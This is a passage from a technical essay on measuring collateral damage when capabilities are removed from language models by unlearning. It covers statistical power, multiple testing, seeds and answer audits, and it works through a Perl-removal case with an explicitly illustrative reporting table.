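The benchmarks for tasks close to the removed one are usually the smallest, such as MMLU's 166 virology questions or the 100 safe biology questions in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. At 60 percent accuracy, the smallest fall that a 164-question benchmark like HumanEval can reliably detect is about 15 points in an unpaired comparison, or 7 points if results are paired by question and 10 percent of answers change. For all 14,042 scored questions of MMLU, these figures are 1.6 and 0.7 points. An evaluation can therefore measure distant tasks very precisely and still miss substantial damage to the close tasks, which are the most likely to suffer.

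Very large losses are visible even on small benchmarks. Zephyr-7B's fall from 87 to 38 correct virology answers, for example, is almost six standard errors even without pairing. But a carefully tuned removal is more likely to cause losses of 3 to 10 points, which often go undetected on small benchmarks.

Pooling similar tasks can help. In Tang and Khanna's table, the pass rate on MBPP's 500 problems fell by only 0.6 points. Across the two coding benchmarks together, correct answers fell by 9 out of 664, or 1.4 points, with an unpaired interval from −6.7 to +4.0. A 14-point loss of general coding ability is therefore much less plausible, though a 6-point loss is still possible. The evaluator should decide beforehand what to pool, and pool only tasks that would probably fail together, since pooling Java with history would hide a loss in Java.

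Pooled questions also have to be independent. If an evaluator sets the same 100 problems in Java, C++ and Rust, a model that misunderstands one problem may fail it three times, so the 300 answers carry less information than answers to 300 separate problems would. Treating each problem as one cluster when calculating the standard error accounts for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report.

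### False alarms when there are many tests

If the removal harmed nothing and each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an evaluation with 24 kept tasks should still produce about 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. SCALPEL's 24 tasks also had only about 50 questions each, so an unpaired test could reliably detect a real drop on one of them only if the drop was at least about 27 points.

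This is another reason not to read much into the HumanEval result. It was the largest fall among 13 scores, and the largest of 13 will often look bad by chance. *evalci* reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 24 tasks, a fall then counts as significant only if its probability by chance is below 0.2 percent. This makes the test less sensitive, so detecting a 3-point fall with paired questions takes about 1,700 questions per task instead of 870. An evaluator looking for damage may prefer to keep the 5 percent threshold for a first pass and retest every suspicious task on new questions. An undamaged task would fail both tests by chance about once in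 400 times.

When the evaluator has to show that every task is within its tolerance, they don't need to correct for multiple tests to prevent a harmful removal from passing, because one bad task is enough to block it. But a harmless removal may fail. If each test has 80 percent power, the probability that 24 independent tests all pass is 0.8²⁴, or about half a percent. Raising that probability to 80 percent takes about 1,800 questions per task instead of 690. Few evaluators can manage this for 24 tasks, so it makes sense to set strict tolerances for the tasks that matter most and looser ones for the rest.

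### Comparing removal methods fairly

Evaluators should compare methods at settings that lower the target task's score by the same amount. Suppose the target is Python, and method A lowers the Python score by 20 points and the Java score by 4, while method B lowers Python by 38 and Java by 9. A lowers Java less at these settings, but if strengthening it until Python falls by 38 points makes Java fall by 15, B is the better choice.

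*Forget What Comes Next* includes a comparison close to this ideal. The researchers taught a small model the occupation and university major of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep their majors. They tested RMU and their own method, PINT, which makes the model's representations less informative about the next word. Both methods brought accuracy on occupations close to chance. Accuracy on majors fell from 99 to 19 percent with RMU but only to 97 percent with PINT, and tuning RMU further did not close the gap.

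A more complete approach is to run each method at many strengths and plot kept-task loss against target loss. The best settings form a curve, called a frontier, that shows the least damage the method did for each amount of forgetting. *Forget What Comes Next* drew these curves for seven methods on eight benchmarks, using about 2,400 settings and 2,000 hours on high-end processors. It ranked the methods by the area under each curve, but that area includes strengths a developer would never use. Someone who needs the Python score below 2 percent should compare the curves at that point, and should plot the loss on a held-out close task such as Java as well as on MMLU.

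Each method needs its own search for settings, with a similar number of trials. Using the same settings for every method is unfair, because a learning rate that is mild for one can be destructive for another. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared RMU with a method called KL Min on a model that accepts images. Both used identical settings, and the same protocol supported opposite conclusions about which was better.

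Another problem is that a single score combining forgetting and kept ability can hide collateral damage. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU. GradDiff ranked last when the combined score included privacy and first when it didn't. Its score for kept ability was 0.79 of the original in both rankings, lower than five of the other seven methods. A developer would learn more about collateral damage from that score than from either ranking.

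### Repeating the removal

Running the same removal again can produce a different model, because chance affects details such as the order of the training examples. Scores can therefore differ between runs even when they are measured perfectly. A random seed is the number that fixes these chance details. This variation matters a great deal for a claim that one method does less damage than another, but it hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to release a particular edited model, since that is the model users will get.

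Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, distinguish the seed used to train the original model from the one used for the removal. With *I* original models and *J* removals from each, the variance of the average result is

(1/*I*) × (σ²ₜ + σ²ᵤ/*J*),

where σₜ is the variation due to the original model and σᵤ the variation due to the removal. Say these are 3 and 2 points. Ten removals from one original model give a standard error of 3.1 points, but one removal from each of five original models gives 1.6. Repeating only the removal cannot bring the error below 3.

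Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each of several tasks and ran ten removals on each classifier. When they removed a whole class of images, accuracy on the kept classes typically varied by less than half a point with three of the methods, but by almost 10 points with a version of SSD. They found a similar problem in language models. Training a large language model 75 times is impractical, but researchers can repeat the last stage of training. Lanyon and colleagues taught a billion-parameter model about TOFU's fictional authors in only about ten minutes. A model learns a skill like Python throughout training, so for such skills it is more realistic to try the removal on several different models.

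Long removals may need more repeats. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) ran its experiments with four seeds, and the results were close together after a few steps but steadily drifted apart. The choice of examples can also matter. Singh compared two compression methods, each calibrated on five different samples of text, and in five of eight cases the better method depended on the sample. A developer could check for this by repeating a removal with a different selection of Python exercises as forget data.

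Researchers often skip these repeats because of the cost. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses paired tests but acknowledges having only one training seed. Tang and Khanna repeated one comparison with three seeds, and their combined score for forgetting and kept ability varied by only about 0.01 across seeds. This suggests that the combined score is fairly stable, but it does not show how much HumanEval scores would vary.

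Error bars based only on seeds are also too narrow for most purposes. As Wang explains, every run uses the same questions, so the spread between runs leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If five runs all solve 68 of 164 problems, the standard error on the model's true pass rate is still almost 4 points.

### Reading the lost answers

A statistically significant drop in a score can occur without a loss of ability. Singh scored the same GSM8K output from one unmodified model with two rules for extracting the final number, and accuracy was 23.2 percent with one rule and 56.6 percent with the other. If removing a task makes a model write "The answer is twelve" instead of "12", a strict rule could show a large drop in math accuracy even though the answers are still correct.

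The evaluator should therefore read the answers that changed, or a random sample of them if there are hundreds, and sort them:

| What went wrong | How to check |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal or blank | Count these separately and repeat the test with multiple choice |
| Answer cut off | Run both models again with a higher length limit |
| Right answer in an unexpected format | Rescore both models with a more tolerant rule |
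| Gibberish | Test other tasks that require writing |
| Fluent but wrong | Treat as a likely loss of ability |

Every correction has to apply to both models, and to the answers gained after the removal as well as those lost. Rescoring only the edited model's failures would make almost any removal look less damaging.

Counting refusals alone can miss incoherent answers. Tang and Khanna's models never refused a question about the authors they were supposed to forget, but with the extra term at full strength, the models often gave repetitive and incoherent answers to those questions.

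Formatting errors and refusals still matter to users, so they should stay in the main score, with the breakdown beside it. Suppose that of the 14 coding problems the model lost, it refused 5, was cut off on 4 and got 5 wrong. If a higher length limit recovers all 4 cut-off answers and changes nothing else, the model has lost 10 problems and gained 8, which is little evidence of an overall loss. The evaluator should still look into the 5 refusals.

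## A complete evaluation: removing Perl programming

Proud and Fram tested whether existing methods could remove one skill from a model whose weights anyone can download. They chose Perl, an older programming language used mostly for short text-processing scripts, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They tried to remove it from Qwen3-8B while preserving the model's ability at two closely related tasks, Python and Bash (the language of the Linux command line), and at general text.

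### The tests and their limits

| Test | Role | Score | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 Perl problems, four programs for each | Target | Share of the 132 programs that work when run | Normalised loss of at least 0.56 |
| Python | Close task | Pass rate | Fall of at most 0.10 |
| Bash | Close task | Pass rate | Fall of at most 0.10 |
| General text | Distant measure | Average prediction loss | Rise of at most 0.05 nats |

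The normalised loss is the share of ability lost, with chance set to zero because guessing does not produce working programs:

normalised loss = (original pass rate − pass rate after the edit) / (original pass rate).

If the original model has a pass rate of 0.50 and the edited model 0.22, the normalised loss is 0.28/0.50, or 0.56. Proud and Fram called a run a clean stop if its loss reached 0.56 and the other three scores were within their limits. A model could therefore keep up to 44 percent of its Perl ability and still count as a clean stop, which would be a poor result for a developer worried about misuse.

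The limits for Python and Bash are in plain pass rate, so how strict they are depends on the model's original pass rate. A drop of 0.10 is a normalised loss of 0.20 if the model started at 0.50, but 0.40 if it started at 0.25.

A rise of 0.05 nats, the natural-logarithm units of prediction loss, makes each correct token about 5 percent less likely on average. This compounds over a long text, so a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 150 times less likely (a factor of *e*^(−5)). A limit of 0.05 nats is fairly strict by the standards of the field. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, allow perplexity to rise by 10 percent when they test the deletion of records from small models. That is a rise of ln 1.10, or 0.095 nats, which is almost twice as large.

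Proud and Fram do not give the number of Python and Bash problems, which affects whether the tests could show that a loss was within a limit of 0.10, or 10 points. Suppose the Bash test had 33 problems with one program each, and 20 percent of the outcomes changed. The 90 percent interval would then extend 13 points either side of the measured loss, so even a measured loss of zero could not show that the model was within the limit. The test would need about 120 problems, or fewer with several programs for each, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that an undamaged model was within the limit.

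### How the removals went

In one run, Proud and Fram applied RMU to all the model's layers. The model's Perl got worse gradually at first, but then its pass rate fell from 0.455 to 0.114 in six steps, or from 60 working programs to 15. An evaluator who tested the model every ten steps could have missed the whole collapse, and would have had no checkpoint to choose from in between.

RepNoise also abruptly removed some of the model's ability to write working Perl, in a single step in every repeat, and the estimated damage to Bash later exceeded the limit each time. Proud and Fram decided how to count these sudden losses after seeing the first results, so the evidence for them is somewhat weaker than the number of repeats suggests.

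Editing a single layer worked better than editing several. All five single-layer runs had a clean stop, while each of the wider edits had one in at most two of five runs. If the width of the edit made no difference, a split of five against zero would occur by chance about once in 250 times, and five against two about once in 12. Width probably matters here, but the edits also differed in their settings and how often Proud and Fram tested the model. Most of the multi-layer edits that removed facts about films stopped cleanly, so a wide edit isn't always destructive.

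A bigger problem with the single-layer result is that Proud and Fram picked the checkpoints afterwards, using scores on the same 33 problems. The result shows that each run contained an acceptable checkpoint, but not that a developer could have found it without already knowing the scores. The scores are also noisy. For the model that fell from 0.50 to 0.22, the 95 percent interval for normalised loss would run from about 0.42 to 0.70 even if its four programs per problem were as informative as four separate problems, and that interval ignores the uncertainty in the original score.

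### Stopping before the damage

Proud and Fram then fixed a stopping rule in advance, which is closer to what a developer would have to do, and applied it during five new all-layer RMU runs. In three of the five, Bash broke its limit before Perl reached its target, so no stopping point could have satisfied both.

Adding Bash to the retain data is an obvious repair, but it did not solve the problem. All five runs with the added data still exceeded the damage limit before Perl reached its target. This does not show that the extra Bash data made things worse. If it had no effect, and eight of the ten runs across both groups were going to fail anyway, all five runs in the second group would fail 22 percent of the time by chance. Proud and Fram also caution that the two groups differed in other ways.

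Many stopping rules do not include a check for collateral damage. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes a method that edits a few layers, checks whether the model has forgotten enough, and adds another layer if it hasn't. A developer who used this rule on Perl would keep widening the edit, and the wider Perl edits were the ones that rarely stopped cleanly. *H2DF* (2026) chooses a checkpoint using a separate set of 200 examples rather than the final test. But its rule also uses only the forget data, and picks the checkpoint at which about half of those examples have reached their target level.

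A better rule would combine a separate selection set with limits on the close tasks:

1. Before the run, fix the Perl target, the damage limits and how often to test. Set aside some problems in every language for the end.
2. At each test, check Bash and Python before Perl. If either seems to have broken its limit, repeat the test on a second batch of problems.
3. If the second batch confirms the damage, return to the last checkpoint that was within every limit. If Perl had not reached its target by then, record the run as a failure.
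4. Test the chosen checkpoint once on the problems set aside at the start.

The third step is the one that developers will be most tempted to skip, by loosening the Bash limit when a run comes close.

The same checkpoint has to meet all the limits, as Gulati and Wunder insist. In one of their settings, the average over three runs met their requirements for both targeted forgetting and preserved ability, but only one of the three models met both. They pass a whole method if every run passes, fail it if every run fails, and otherwise call the result inconclusive, so a method that fails in three of five runs is inconclusive. A developer who plans to release one model needs only the verdict on that model.

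The evaluator also has to test the copy that users will receive. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release the weights in a 16-bit format, which can represent fewer values. In Proud and Fram's example, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00006 apart. An edit that moves a weight by 0.00001 covers less than half that distance, so rounding restores the weight's original value. A removal that changes weights only slightly could therefore pass every test in 32 bits and be partly undone on release. Counting the weights that rounding restores does not show how much the model's behaviour will change. In one set of fine-tuned models, rounding cancelled 37 to 41 percent of the weight changes with little effect on behaviour. It is simpler to run the whole test suite on the 16-bit copy.

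A clean result at release also does not show that the removal will last, which is a separate question with its own tests.

### What each kept task contributed

Bash was the most valuable part of the suite. Without it, an evaluator would have had no direct sign of the damage that ended three of the five runs, and might have passed some of those models on Python and general text alone. Bash was a sensible choice even before the results, because Perl took a lot of its syntax from Unix shells and tools.

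Testing Python mainly helps to interpret a drop in the Bash score. If the Bash score drops and the Python score doesn't, the damage is probably confined to scripting and text processing. If both drop, the model has more likely lost some general programming ability. Far more people write Python than Perl, so a developer would also want to know about a modest loss in Python, whatever its cause.

Without testing on general text, the evaluator could not tell a loss of programming ability from a general breakdown. Measuring text loss also takes very little compute and can reveal extreme damage. When Gulati and Wunder varied the strength of gradient ascent with retain training, the model appeared to have forgotten the deleted records in four of seven settings. In all four, perplexity on the retained records had also risen, by factors ranging from 13 to 49 million.

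### What the suite leaves untested

None of the four tests covers mathematics, although mathematics performance fell when *Reveal and Release* removed Python. There is some evidence that programming and mathematics are separable. Li, Sun and Weng found that in most layers of Llama-3-8B, the average activity on coding problems was almost at right angles to the average activity on mathematics problems. But this compares only averages, and some individual neurons respond to both, so the evaluator should still include a few hundred new mathematics problems.

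Another gap is testing for damage to other programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent different programming languages in closely aligned ways, and that JavaScript is the best match for both PHP and Python. Ruby and PHP both borrowed from Perl, so they seem the best languages to test. *MultiPL-E* (2022) translates the HumanEval and MBPP problems from Python into 18 other languages, including Perl, Bash and Ruby. Because the problems are the same in each language, an evaluator can look for those that the edited model still solves in JavaScript but no longer solves in Ruby. Such failures are probably due to the language rather than the difficulty of the problem.

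The evaluator should also test whether the model can still use regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text. They are central to Perl, but people also use them in Python, Bash and text editors. Removing Perl could easily damage this ability, and general programming exercises could miss the damage because they seldom require regular expressions.

Reading Perl is a disputed ability, like translating an old Python script. *CRUXEval-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides a suitable test, with 500 problems in each of 19 languages, including Perl. The model sees a short program and has to predict its output for a given input, or an input that would produce a given output. Models trained only on Python still correctly predicted between 16 and 26 percent of the outputs in other languages, so an edited model that scores 20 percent on Perl may know no Perl and be reasoning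 from what it knows of other languages. A model that can no longer write Perl may also still understand it, just as the geography facts reappeared under Yes/No questions. Proud and Fram acknowledge that their test does not prove the skill is gone.

Short Bash problems also test little of how an AI agent uses the command line. An agent could pass them even if it had lost the ability to read an error message and try again. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted the commands in 15,389 task attempts by the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the commands that changed something or ran a program, about a third wrote text to files, 21 percent ran Python and 12 percent used git. Of the turns with a command, 72 percent included one that only inspected files or output. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), agents used more than 720 different Linux commands.

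Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests this kind of work directly. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it has 89 tasks, such as configuring a system or debugging a programming environment, and a program checks each result. With so few tasks, it can reliably detect only falls of about 13 points or more if 20 percent of the outcomes change. Many of the tasks may also be too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, in which case the original model would score too low for a loss to show. InterCode may suit a model of this size better. According to *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (2024), it lets a model work interactively in Bash on problems from simpler datasets.

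The distant measures should include more than general text loss, since a model can predict text well and still answer badly. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also measures MMLU performance, repetitiveness, and the share of answers that a judge prefers to the original model's. It counts a share below one half as damage and gives no credit for improvements, which is sensible because greater fluency does not make up for losing Bash.

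Finally, the evaluator could add a control run that trains the original model for the same number of steps on ordinary text, without removing anything. Gulati and Wunder found that a routine update of this kind changed the loss on the records in question 6 to 13 percent as much as real deletion did. If the Bash score falls by 4 points in the control run and by 11 in the removal run, removing Perl probably caused about 7 points of the drop. All 11 points still count as damage, but the developer could try to avoid the other 4 by training more gently.

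### A table for reporting the result

The table below is a reusable template. **Every number is invented for illustration.** Scores are percentages and losses are in percentage points, except for general text, which is in nats. Brackets contain the 90 percent interval, calculated from the answers that changed.

Perl passes if the whole interval is above the required loss. A kept task gets a pass or a fail only if the whole interval is on one side of its limit. Reading Perl has no verdict because the developer and the evaluator did not agree beforehand that the model should keep it. The whole removal fails if any row fails, and it cannot pass if any row is undecided. Beside the table, the evaluator should record which copy of the model they tested, how they chose the checkpoint, and how many runs they tried.

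In this example, the model passes the tests of Python, mathematics, written replies and general text, so an evaluator who ran only those tests would have approved it.

| Test | Role | Items | Before | After | Loss | Limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Perl | Target | 400 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 48.0 (43.8 to 52.2) | At least 40 | Pass |
| Writing Python | Close, protected | 500 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 (−1.2 to 3.2) | At most 5 | Pass |
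| Writing Bash | Close, held out | 400 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 11.0 (7.5 to 14.5) | At most 5 | **Fail** |
| Writing Ruby | Close, held out | 400 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 3.5 (0.5 to 6.5) | At most 5 | Undecided |
| Shell tasks for agents | Close, held out | 200 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) | At most 5 | Undecided |
| Reading Perl | Disputed | 500 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 19.0 (15.4 to 22.6) | None | Report only |
| New mathematics problems | Distant | 1,000 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) | At most 3 | Pass |
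| Acceptable written replies | Distant | 500 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) | At most 3 | Pass |
| General text (nats) | Distant | 2,000 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) | At most 0.05 | Pass |
| **Whole removal** | | | | | | | **Fail, because of Bash** |
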